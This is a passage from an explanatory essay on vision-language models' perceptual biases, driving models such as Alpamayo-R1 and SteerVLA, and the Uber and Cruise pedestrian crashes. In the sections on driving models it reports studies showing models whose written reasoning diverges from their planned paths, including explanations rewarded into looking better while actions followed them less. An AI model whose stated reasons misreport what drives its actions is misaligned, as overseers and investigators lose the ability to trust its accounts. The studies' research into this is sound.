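Accuracy here is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect network would score 1. A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, which had supplied no training data.

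A program that recognized only the hospital could have got most of the way to the higher figure. About 92% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20% of those without. If the program gives every Mount Sinai X-ray the same high score and every NIH X-ray the same low one, a random X-ray with pneumonia scores higher than a random one without it with probability 0.92 × 0.80 ≈ 0.74. The two scores are equal with probability of about 0.25. Counting a tie as half a success gives about 0.86, in line with the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues got.

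The researchers trained a network only to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays. They also mapped which parts of the picture affected its answer. The maps highlighted the corners, where technicians place a small metal marker to show which side is left or right. The marker identifies the hospital but gives no information about the lungs.

Zech and colleagues then selected training X-rays so that both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia. A network trained on these did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from the two training hospitals. When they made the rates differ by a factor of ten, the network scored higher at the training hospitals but lower in Indiana. This is better evidence than the maps that the difference in rates caused the problem. The original network had also learned something about pneumonia, since 0.815 is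 far above guessing. But nobody could have predicted from its excellent results at the first two hospitals how accurate it would be at another.

### Animals with an extra leg

Vision-language models learn many facts from text, including how many legs animals have. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested whether this knowledge interferes with counting. They used image generators to give 23 birds a third leg and 68 mammals a fifth. They also made one change each to logos, flags, chessboards and the grids of other board games, such as adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They checked all the generated pictures and discarded any that were unclear. They then asked the models neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal has.

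Five leading models of early 2025 answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. Their average accuracy was 17% on the altered pictures and 2% on the altered animals. The 17% overstates their ability, because one of the seven tasks consists of yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, where guessing gives 50%.

For the animals, about 94% of the answers gave the usual number of legs. If the models were simply bad at counting, their errors should be spread over many numbers. When Vo and colleagues removed the background, average accuracy over all the tasks rose from 17% to 38%. When they instead wrote the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above the picture, accuracy dropped by more than four points. Both changes affect how easy the subject is to recognize, but not how hard the stripes or legs are to count.

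They also looked inside a small open model, LLaVA-OneVision, which consists of an image encoder followed by a language model. A probe trained on the encoder's output could tell five-legged animals from four-legged ones 95% of the time. The complete model almost always answered "four", so it scored 50%, the same as guessing. The encoder's output contained the information, but the model's answers didn't reflect it, much as with the block towers in Schulze Buschoff and colleagues' study.

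Memory can't be the whole explanation. One of the seven tasks used grids that Vo and colleagues invented. The number of dots or tally marks in each cell followed a simple pattern, except in one odd cell. No model can have memorized these grids, yet accuracy on the odd cell was only 22%, and 43% of the answers fitted the pattern of the surrounding cells. So the models answer according to what the context leads one to expect, whether the context is a familiar animal or the rest of the picture.

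Telling the models to answer only from what was visible raised their accuracy by about two points. Vo and colleagues gave two models two labeled pictures as examples, one of a four-legged animal and one of a five-legged animal, and a hint that the next animal was unusual. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61%, but the accuracy of o4-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers, rose only from 0.2% to 8%. Some of o4-mini's written reasoning treated the labels as mistakes.

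Training a model to point at what it counts works much better for animals. Moondream-2B, a tiny model by current standards, must give the position of each thing it counts, and it was right about 74% of the altered animals. Molmo-72B, which points only some of the time, scored 49% overall and 90% when it pointed. These results make it hard to argue that such networks can't count a fifth leg. Pointing doesn't solve the problem for every kind of picture, though, since Moondream-2B still got only 17% of the logos right.

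### Newer models

Vo and colleagues later added GPT-5, which got 31% of the altered pictures right. It had become good at the chessboards (85%) but got only 5% of the animals right. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) found similar results with a separate set of altered pictures. GPT-5 counted correctly in 93% of the original pictures and 15% of the altered ones, and nearly all its errors followed prior knowledge. On altered medical pictures, 66% of its answers followed prior knowledge. But on pictures from industry, it did better with the altered versions (85%) than with the originals (73%), so the problem evidently depends on how strong the expectation is.

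The largest test with recent models is *CounterCount*, by Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026). It has 554 pairs of pictures, each showing a normal and an altered version of the same scene. It mostly uses small numbers because models count worse as numbers grow. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, chose among four answers.

| | Normal pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
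| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B, the best on altered pictures | not given here | 64.6% |

(The figures for people come from a majority vote among 25 of them for each picture, which hides individual mistakes.)

These scores are much higher than the 2% for legs in 2025, but the pictures and questions differ, so probably only part of the rise is progress. The pattern of errors has stayed the same. In 77% of their mistakes on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number. When the picture had fewer legs or ears than usual, they gave the usual number about two thirds of the time, compared with 22% to 36% when it had more.

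Alzahrani and colleagues also looked for what triggers the usual answer. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the word isn't the trigger. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by about four points, as did a warning that some images were altered. Most of the scores come from models with reasoning switched off, but switching it on in four open-weight models added only about four points.

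In two models they measured attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the picture contributes to the answer. The altered parts had more weight when the answer was correct than when it was wrong, by 35% in one model and 20% in the other. In these models, unlike in infants, something unexpected doesn't reliably attract more attention.

In *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), training on simple drawings of birds and four-legged animals with various numbers of legs raised two small models' counting accuracy on the altered animals from 0% to between 22% and 35%. Their gains on the logos and other objects were smaller and less consistent.

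### Water in a taller glass

Unlike counting legs, which requires only one picture, Piaget's conservation tasks require judging whether an amount has stayed the same after its appearance changes. In the most famous one, an adult pours water from a wide glass into a tall, narrow one and asks the child whether there is still as much to drink. A four-year-old typically says that the taller glass has more. Most children begin to answer correctly between the ages of five and eight, usually for rows of counters before water.

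*Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) turned these tasks into 192 short videos, 48 each for number, length, volume and size. For example, someone spreads out a row of coins or flattens a ball of playdough. The model gets 3 to 16 frames, including the first and last, and chooses one of three answers: the amounts are the same, or one or the other is larger.

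The right answer for all of these videos is "the same", so a model could get full marks without using the video. The researchers therefore filmed 192 matching videos, with the same setting and objects, in which the amount does change. Varying the frames and the wording of the question gave 23,040 trials, and the researchers tested 112 models.

The models' average accuracy ranged from about 20% to 69%, against 33% for guessing. Six adults who answered a sample of 864 questions were right 98% of the time. Models that did better on the original videos tended to do worse on the matching ones (correlation −0.51), as expected if they differed mainly in how often they said "the same".

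A stricter score counts a pair only if the model gets both videos right. On this score, 82 of the 112 models got less than 10%. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got more than a third of the pairs. Luo and colleagues treat a third as the chance level here too, but random guessing among three answers would get both videos right only one time in nine. The better models therefore did somewhat better than guessing, while many of the others did worse, as would a model that always gives the same answer.

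To see where the fixed answer comes from, the researchers gave 62 models blank white pictures in place of all the video frames. The models answered "the same" between 71% and 86% of the time, depending on how they had answered the real video. Without any pictures, they gave that answer between 68% and 74% of the time. The wording of the question is evidently enough to suggest the answer, perhaps because texts about child psychology nearly always describe tasks in which nothing changes.

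This bias explains much of the result, but not all of it. With the real videos, the models got only 60% of the original tasks right, fewer than if they had answered as they do to blank pictures. The models tend to give an older child's answer to blank pictures, but seeing the water rise in the narrow glass must have pushed some of their answers toward "more", which is the mistake a four-year-old makes.

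Neither showing more frames nor explaining conservation at the start of the question reliably helped. Asking the models to reason step by step made them worse on number and length. In one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, wrong answers of "the same" were associated with extra attention to the first frame, as if the model had not updated its picture of the scene. As in the tests with objects hidden in videos, the models' weakness seems to be keeping track of something over time.

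The comparison with children has limits. Children pass number tasks earlier if a naughty teddy bear appears to disturb the counters by accident, presumably because an adult who rearranges things and then asks about them seems to expect a different answer. A child can therefore fail by reading too much into the question. But children get past this within a few years, whereas model size explained only about 2% of the variation in scores on the original tasks, though it explained 24% for the videos with a real change. The best models in the study date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

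### Do larger models have more core knowledge?

Several of the same researchers had earlier compared many abilities at once. Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, which appeared in its final form in 2025, gave 230 models 1,503 questions about pictures and videos. The questions cover 12 abilities, which the researchers arranged by Piaget's stages. Here are six of them, beginning with those they place earliest:

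| Ability | People | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects still exist | 88% | 53% | 43% | 57% |
| Objects persist as whole things | 79% | 63% | 65% | 64% |
| What someone else can see | 92% | 43% | 29% | 55% |
| Conservation | 89% | 70% | 82% | 78% |
| What someone wants | 82% | 85% | 80% | 88% |
| Using tools | 92% | 97% | 98% | 98% |

The models matched people on the abilities that children acquire late but fell behind on most of those they acquire early, another example of Moravec's paradox. Larger models did better mainly on the late abilities. Accuracy rose significantly less with size for seven of the nine earlier abilities, and it fell for seeing from someone else's position. Li and colleagues conclude that making models larger will not give them core knowledge.

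This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Infants are supposed to know that objects persist, yet adults got 21% of the questions about this wrong, so the questions must also require other abilities. The conservation scores also look much better than those on Luo and colleagues' paired videos, which suggests that an unpaired test can conceal large weaknesses. The models differed in more than size, and training has since changed a good deal in ways that a line fitted to model size can't predict.

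A smaller experiment in the same paper does use pairs. The researchers altered 45 pictures so that the right answer to the same question was reversed. Some models, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals and worse than chance on the altered versions, as a model that relied on familiar patterns would. Others did the reverse. Most models were above chance on both versions, but unlike people, almost none did about equally well on the two.

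Other results on size are mixed, so size alone is evidently a poor guide to how well a model handles these pictures. Vo and colleagues found that the larger versions of two open models gave the usual answer more often than the smaller ones. Among the newer models in Alzahrani and colleagues' study, the larger ones did better on the altered pictures in every family except Gemma-3.

### People misjudge pictures too

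Human vision also fails in systematic ways, so the models' errors may not mean anything. Lines of equal length can look unequal because of what surrounds them. People also overlook large changes. In a 1998 experiment by Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin, a stranger asked pedestrians for directions, and two people carrying a door walked between them. Behind the door, someone else took the stranger's place. About half of the pedestrians did not notice.

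People who only glance at a picture make the same mistake as the models, apparently because they too expect the usual number of legs. Vo and colleagues showed 78 people pictures of normal and altered animals for different lengths of time. After 0.2 seconds, people counted the altered animals' legs correctly only 50% of the time, and about a third of all their answers were biased toward the usual number. They were right 70% of the time after half a second and 94% after two seconds.

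But people recover with a little more time, and the models recover much less. In three models that reason in writing, accuracy on a subset of the questions rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then declined. The pedestrians' mistake also differs from the models' because nobody had asked them to watch the stranger's face and they were busy giving directions, whereas the models miscounted what they were asked to count.

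Illusions show a difference in the kind of error. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look different because large circles surround one and small circles the other. Someone who has never heard of it tends to get the original wrong and is right to say that the circles differ in a version where they really do. The five models on average showed the opposite pattern. They were right about 78% of the original illusions and 24% of the altered ones. They answered like someone who has read about the illusion and doesn't check the picture. (Claude Sonnet 3.7 was an exception and did better on the altered versions.)

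In one of Vo and colleagues' tests, the model o4-mini could write small programs to crop and enlarge the picture. It did so for about 30% of the questions and got 52% of those right, compared with 25% overall, though it may have used the programs on easier questions.

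## What a new driver already knows, and what pretraining supplies instead

A driver has less time to correct a mistaken first glance than someone looking at a picture. A car at 50 km/h covers about 28 meters in two seconds, so the driver has to know beforehand what to look out for. LeCun argues that people already have much of this knowledge from childhood and that machines lack it.

### Twenty hours of practice

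Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) presents his argument by comparing teenagers with automated driving systems. A teenager with no previous experience can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. The best automated driving systems (hardware and software that drive without a human, within stated limits) need millions or billions of labeled examples and millions of simulated practice runs, and they still drive less reliably than people.

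LeCun's explanation is that the teenager already has a world model. His position paper from the same year gives the example of taking a bend too fast. A system that learns by trial and error may need thousands of attempts to learn to slow down, while a person can predict the skid from what they know about moving objects. *A Path Towards Human-Level AI* (LeCun, 2022) puts a question about teenagers beside a chart of what infants learn in their first 14 months, including object permanence, gravity and other people's goals. In later slides, LeCun (2024) again used the 20 hours to introduce a list of what machines lack, including world models and common sense.

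In an interview published as *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, he called it "entirely possible" that cars will one day drive themselves anywhere without common sense. But he thought companies such as Wayve had been too optimistic in expecting large networks to learn almost anything from enough data.

Twenty hours is somewhat low. California requires 50 hours of supervised practice from learners under 18, and New South Wales requires 120 from most learners under 25. Britain sets no minimum, but the agency that runs its driving test says learners average about 45 hours of lessons and 22 hours of private practice. A child who rides in a car for half an hour a day also spends about 2,900 hours as a passenger by age 16, though not all of that time is spent looking out of the window.

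The larger figures weaken the comparison only slightly. *Alpamayo-R1* (Nvidia, 2025) describes a driving model developed with 80,000 hours of recorded driving, nearly 700 times what a learner in New South Wales needs. LeCun's reference to labeled examples is less accurate now, because most of these recordings need no labeling by hand. The human driver's next action serves as the right answer.

A more serious problem is that "learning to drive" can mean reaching different levels of skill. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, calculated that in 2014 and 2015, per mile driven, drivers aged 16 and 17 had about four and a half times as many crashes as drivers aged 30 to 59, and about three times as many fatal crashes. The teenagers still had only about one police-reported crash every 70,000 miles. So after a few dozen hours of practice, people can handle nearly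 everything they meet on the road, which supports LeCun, but they drive much worse than they will later.

Teenagers also take more risks than adults, so their age explains part of the difference. But age can't easily explain how fast the crash rate falls. Dan Mayhew and colleagues found that the rate among new drivers in Nova Scotia dropped by about 40% in seven months, which is too short a time for them to mature much.

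Pnina Gershon and colleagues (2018) put cameras and sensors in the cars of 90 teenagers in Virginia. The teenagers had crashes and near misses eight times as often in their first three months of driving alone as in their last three months of supervised practice. Teenagers presumably drive more carefully with a parent in the car, but the parent may also notice hazards for them.

### Looking past the parked truck

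Experiments on hazard anticipation suggest what new drivers fail to notice. Anuj Pradhan and colleagues (2005) tracked people's eyes in a driving simulator. In one scene, a truck was parked just before a crosswalk, where it would hide anyone about to step out. No pedestrian appeared, and the researchers recorded only whether drivers looked toward where one could have.

Over all the scenes, drivers of 16 and 17 who had held a license for less than six months looked toward the hidden danger about 35% of the time. Drivers aged 19 to 29 did so about 50% of the time, and drivers aged 60 to 75 about 66%. (Even the most experienced group missed a third of the dangers.)

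Since they were babies, the novices had expected hidden objects to keep existing. Any of them could surely have explained that a truck can hide a pedestrian, but they didn't think of it while they were busy driving.

Pradhan's group found further evidence for this when they gave young drivers a short computer exercise in which they marked on street plans where a hidden road user might be. On real roads afterwards, these drivers looked at the important places 64% of the time, compared with 37% for young drivers who hadn't done the exercise. Such a short exercise can't have taught anyone that hidden people exist, so it must have taught the drivers when to think of them.

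Scanning the road better may not prevent many crashes, however. In a trial with more than 5,000 new drivers in California, young men who did a version of the exercise had about 24% fewer crashes over the following year, but young women who did it did not have fewer crashes.

People therefore seem to learn in childhood what can happen, such as that a person may be behind the truck and that children run after balls. With practice, they learn to control the car, judge gaps in traffic, and look in the right place early enough to brake. LeCun is right that a teenager would need far more than 20 hours of practice without that childhood knowledge. But even 120 hours isn't enough to learn everything that practice teaches.

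### From describing a road to driving on it

LeCun's remedy is to give machines a world model. LeCun (2026) describes systems at AMI Labs that predict the consequences of possible actions and search for actions that accomplish a task. Many developers of driving systems instead use pretraining to replace what people learn in childhood. They take a vision-language model, which has learned facts about roadworks, fire engines and children from the internet, and train it further to output a path for the car. The result is called a vision-language-action model.

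Pretraining should help most with the long tail of situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter. A company may record thousands of hours of traffic without filming a sofa in the middle of the road, but the internet has plenty of information about sofas. LeCun would expect a pretrained model to miss a lot, because he thinks most human knowledge is not verbal.

Alpamayo-R1 works in three steps:

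1. Cameras record the road. In most of the reported tests there were two of them, both facing forward, one with a wide view and one with a telephoto lens. An encoder turns each picture into about 160 tokens, and the model also gets the car's recent motion.
2. A vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason writes a short chain of causes. For example, it may write that the car is stopping because of a stop sign and other vehicles in the intersection.
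3. A second network plans the next six seconds or so. It starts with random numbers and refines them in a few rounds, using what the vision-language model has computed from both the pictures and the text.

The plan consists of 64 pairs of numbers, one pair for every tenth of a second. Each pair contains an acceleration $a$ and a curvature $\kappa$, which says how sharply the path bends. A short calculation turns these into the car's speed $v$ and direction $\theta$, roughly as follows:

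$$v_{i+1} = v_i + a_i\,\Delta t, \qquad \theta_{i+1} \approx \theta_i + \kappa_i\, v_i\,\Delta t$$

with $\Delta t = 0.1$ seconds. The car's position follows from its speed and direction, so the model can't plan a sudden jump sideways.

To teach the model to write about causes, Nvidia prepared 700,000 video clips with explanations. Each explanation had to name a decision from a fixed list, such as yielding or changing lanes, because older collections were full of vague advice to be cautious. The people who wrote explanations had to list possible causes using only the two seconds of video before the decision. They saw what the driver did only after making this list, which kept them from citing later events. Language models such as GPT-5 wrote most of the explanations, and people wrote or checked about a tenth.

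A model trained this way may still write one thing and do another. Nvidia therefore added reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error stage that makes the model more likely to repeat high-scoring answers. For one part of the score, another model rated the explanation from 0 to 5. A set of rules added a point if the planned path matched the maneuver in the text. The rest depended on how close the path was to the human driver's, with penalties for collisions and jerky driving.

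When Nvidia rewarded only the explanations, their average rating rose from 3.1 to 4.5, but the consistency between text and path fell from 0.62 to 0.53. The model had learned to explain itself better and to follow its explanations less. Rewarding consistency as well raised it to 0.85. (The rating model was also the judge in the final test, and the consistency rules apparently were too, so these scores may be flattering.)

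### How much Alpamayo-R1 gained

Nvidia first compared planned paths with the paths human drivers had taken. The model proposed six paths, and only the one closest to the human driver's counted. On difficult scenes, a model trained to output only paths was off by 0.994 meters on average, while one that also wrote out causes was off by 0.868, an improvement of about 12%. On more ordinary scenes, the improvement was about 5%.

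A third version output only its planned maneuvers, without their causes, and was off by 0.928 meters on the difficult scenes. So about half of the gain came from stating the maneuvers, and reasoning about their causes could account for only the other half.

Nvidia also let the models drive in 75 simulated scenarios built from real recordings. The share of scenarios in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%. Nvidia reports a 25% reduction in close encounters with other road users, but this was a drop from 4% to 3%, or about one scenario, with margins of error of two or three points. The two models drove almost exactly the same distance between close encounters that were the car's own fault. The other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, so the test can't show how well the model deals with people who react to it.

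### Separating the reasoning from the steering

*SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) divides the work more strictly between two models. A high-level model receives the front camera picture, the car's recent speed and heading, and a navigation command. It describes the other road users and then writes an instruction, such as to accelerate cautiously while moving slightly left around a construction site. A low-level model plans the path from the picture and this instruction, but does not receive the description.

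The low-level model needs detailed instructions, which existing driving data rarely contains. Gao and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, write them from the car's recorded movements. "Continuing straight" might become an instruction to accelerate normally, then hold the speed while drifting slightly right.

The researchers tested SteerVLA on 220 simulated routes. The score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each traffic violation. SteerVLA scored 90.71, compared with 85.94 for SimLingo, the best earlier system. Dividing the work accounted for 2.87 points of the improvement, and the richer descriptions and instructions for the remaining 1.90. On a selection of rare situations such as accidents and blocked intersections, SteerVLA's advantage was 8.04 points. It did worse than SimLingo at merging.

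SteerVLA's gains in rare situations are consistent with it having more everyday knowledge, but Gao and colleagues chose those situations themselves. SimLingo also starts from a pretrained vision-language model, so the comparison is better evidence about how to use such a model than about what pretraining contributes. On recordings of real traffic, SteerVLA did only about as well as existing methods. It also took 2.51 seconds to compute each plan, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel 35 meters. Gao and colleagues did not try to speed it up.

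### When the plan departs from the stated reasons

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, tested whether such models' driving matches their written reasoning. They recorded 1,000 nine-second scenes in and around Karlsruhe and elsewhere in southwestern Germany. The dataset, KITScenes LongTail, includes accidents, road closures, snow, construction zones and overtaking at more than 100 km/h.

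They compare four actions in each scene, namely the steering and the acceleration in the first three seconds of the plan and in the last two. A small language model turns the text about each action into a list of numbers $z$. The program then finds which allowed action, such as "decelerate slightly", has the most similar list $\mu_c$:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c}\, \cos(z, \mu_c)$$

Simple rules classify the planned path in the same terms. At city speeds, for instance, a path that ends 0.6 meters to the left of straight ahead counts as steering slightly left. The coherence score is the share of the four actions on which text and path agree.

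When they disagreed, Wagner and colleagues also checked which was better. They turned the stated actions into a path with a simple model of how a car moves, and scored both paths from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like the expert. They tested four models built for driving, three built for robots and three general-purpose ones:

| Model | Built for | All four actions agree | Stated actions better, when they disagree |
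|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Driving | 29% | 86% |
| OneVL | Driving | 39% | 80% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Driving | 16% | 46% |
| Alpamayo 2 | Driving | 14% | 38% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | Robots | 50% | 76% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | Robots | 44% | 68% |
| Molmo2-ER | Robots | 3% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | General use | 39% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | General use | 33% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General use | 30% | 85% |

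(The last column leaves out ties.)

Text and path therefore disagreed somewhere in 50% to 97% of the scenes. These rates make the disagreement look worse than it is, because a scene counts as a disagreement if even one of its four actions doesn't match. Individual actions matched 50% to 77% of the time. Even at 77%, if the matches were independent, all four would match in only about 35% of scenes. The test may also be unfair to the Alpamayo models, which usually write a single sentence and may not mention what the car will do in the last two seconds.

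For eight of the ten models, the stated actions were usually better than the planned path. Wagner and colleagues conclude that these models reason adequately but fail to act on their reasoning. However, the researchers had used 500 other scenes from the same collection to tune the program that turned the stated actions into a path, whereas the models had to plan without such preparation. Some of the stated actions' advantage may come from that tuning and not from better reasoning.

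The two Alpamayo models were the exception. They planned the best paths of the ten models, and when a path departed from what the model had written, the departure was right more often than not. The better of the two still averaged only 5.06 out of 10, where 4 means a safe path that ignores the navigation instruction.

### Does the written reasoning do anything?

Agreement between text and path wouldn't show that the text guides the car. OneVL's text and path agreed more often than those of any other driving model in the table, but OneVL plans the path before it generates the text, so the text can't affect the path.

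Wagner and colleagues tested whether text matters where it could by removing it. The scores barely changed, going from 5.06 to 5.10 for Alpamayo 2 and from 4.69 to 4.81 for Alpamayo 1.5. They also made the two models write more and more randomly until the text was gibberish, and the models still planned mostly sensible paths. *VLADriveBench* (2026) explains that this is possible because the part of Alpamayo that plans the path has access to the camera information as well as the text.

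Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, changed what the text meant. If a model had written that it would stop for a pedestrian in the crosswalk, they might replace this with a statement that the way was clear. They then measured how far the path moved, and subtracted how far it moved when they merely reworded the original text:

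$$\Delta = d_{\text{changed meaning}} - d_{\text{reworded}}$$

In the four models they tested, a change of meaning moved the path only a little compared with blanking out the cameras.

These results show that a passenger or an investigator can't rely on the text to learn why the car did something. They don't show that the models drive badly, since a car should keep braking for a pedestrian even when it is given a false statement that the road is clear.

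They don't necessarily contradict Nvidia's finding that reasoning improves planning, because the experiments are different. Nvidia compared models trained with and without explanations, whereas Wagner and colleagues removed the text from models already trained with it. Learning to explain thousands of decisions may teach a network which parts of a scene matter, even if it later plans mostly from the pictures. Driving instructors sometimes ask pupils to comment aloud as they drive for a similar reason.

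Reinforcement learning has not solved the problem. Manalu and colleagues note that the Alpamayo-R1 they tested had no reinforcement learning, unlike the version that had a consistency score of 0.85 in Nvidia's paper. But Alpamayo 1.5 did have it, and its text and path still fully agreed in only 16% of the German scenes. The two scores aren't directly comparable because they use different rules and different roads. A short exercise got young drivers to use what they knew on real roads, and nobody has yet shown anything as convincing for these models.

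### On the road and in the laboratory

Nvidia has driven Alpamayo-R1 in a test vehicle in city traffic and reports that no human had to intervene, but not how far the car went. The model needed 99 milliseconds for each plan, 70 of them for writing. Nvidia has also published the program that runs the model, and *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) examines that program in detail. Nvidia released the models in January 2026 and presented them as teacher models that developers could use to train smaller networks for cars. SteerVLA has driven only in simulation, and Wagner and colleagues tested their ten models only on recordings.

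Waymo, which carries paying passengers in driverless cars, uses some of the same ideas. In December 2025, the company described its driving model as combining a fast network that processes sensor data with a slower vision-language model, trained with the help of Google's Gemini, for rare and complicated scenes. Outside researchers can't remove the vision-language model and see what changes, as they did with Alpamayo, so they can't tell how much it contributes to the driving.

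## Two crashes in which a system lost track of a person

Outsiders seldom learn what happened inside a company's driving system, but investigators of two American crashes obtained the cars' records and published much of what they found. In both cases, the sensors detected a woman crossing the road on foot, and the software then lost track of her. Both systems worked in stages, first detecting objects, then following them from moment to moment (called tracking), and then predicting where they would go.

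### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a 49-year-old woman pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had converted into a test car for its automated driving system hit her at about 39 mph (63 km/h) and killed her. A safety operator in the driver's seat was responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

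The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Its program labeled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted the object's path from two things. One was the usual goal of objects with that label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, normally continues along the lane. The other was the object's earlier positions. In the simplest case, two positions $x_1$ and $x_2$, measured a time $\Delta t$ apart, give the object's velocity $v$, and this gives its position a time $\tau$ later:

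$$v = \frac{x_2 - x_1}{\Delta t}, \qquad x(\tau) \approx x_2 + v\,\tau$$

One position alone gives no velocity. Whenever the label changed, Uber's program discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. It then usually predicted that the object would stand still. (The real calculation took many other factors into account.)

| Seconds before impact | Speed of car | Label | Predicted path and response |
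|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Alternates between standing still and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Standing still |
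| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the program plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path; the program recognizes an emergency and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | The delay ends; an alarm sounds and the program plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 mph | | The operator takes the steering wheel |

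The car slowed slightly before the last line or two because it was going to turn right at the next intersection, not because of the woman.

In the table, the program never predicts that she will cross the road. When it kept a label long enough to assign her a velocity, it also assigned her the wrong goal, which was to stay in her lane as vehicles and bicycles usually do. Labeling her as a pedestrian might not have been enough either, because the program gave pedestrians no goal away from crosswalks. It could still predict a crossing from their speed if it kept recognizing them as pedestrians.

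Her actual movement was easy to predict. Judging by the layout of the road, she walked roughly 30 feet in those 5.6 seconds, an ordinary pace. When she entered the lane next to the car's, 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet away. Even within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the program could brake, the car could have stopped in about 140 feet.

The one-second delay made things worse. Uber had added it because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake hard unnecessarily, and relied on the operator to act in the meantime. But the program didn't alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the program would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. By then it was too late to prevent the collision, so the program sounded the alarm and planned to slow down gently, although hard braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

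### The operator and the company

Phone records show that the operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put the phone. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin responding in time to prevent the crash.

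The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but it blamed Uber for creating the conditions that led to it. People are very poor at monitoring a system that seldom fails, and Uber had few safeguards against this. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The division that developed the cars had more than 1,000 employees and no safety department. According to the NTSB, the woman's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of methamphetamine, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed to the crash.

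Uber had also set Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its emergency braking switched on, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. In the simulation, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed to less than 10 mph before hitting her in the other three.

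Uber stopped all testing on public roads the next day. It resumed testing nine months later on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. In December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, a developer of automated driving systems. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

### San Francisco, October 2023

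On the evening of October 2, 2023, an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, waited at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman started to cross on the far side of the intersection, against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her. The Nissan hit her at almost 22 mph and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which also hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then drove about 20 feet with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries, and the driver of the Nissan fled.

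Cruise (2024) published a report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, together with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Large parts of the analysis are blacked out. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) says Exponent has a reputation for working with defendants. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) combined the report's separate timelines into one and judged the car more harshly than Exponent had.

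The robotaxi had tracked the woman since she was on the sidewalk. Almost five seconds before it hit her, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but the program didn't account for that possibility. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, and one of the robotaxi's cameras recorded that first impact. About a second later, the program stopped tracking her and then detected her only intermittently. She landed in the robotaxi's lane, about 21 feet in front of its bumper, 0.78 seconds before it hit her.

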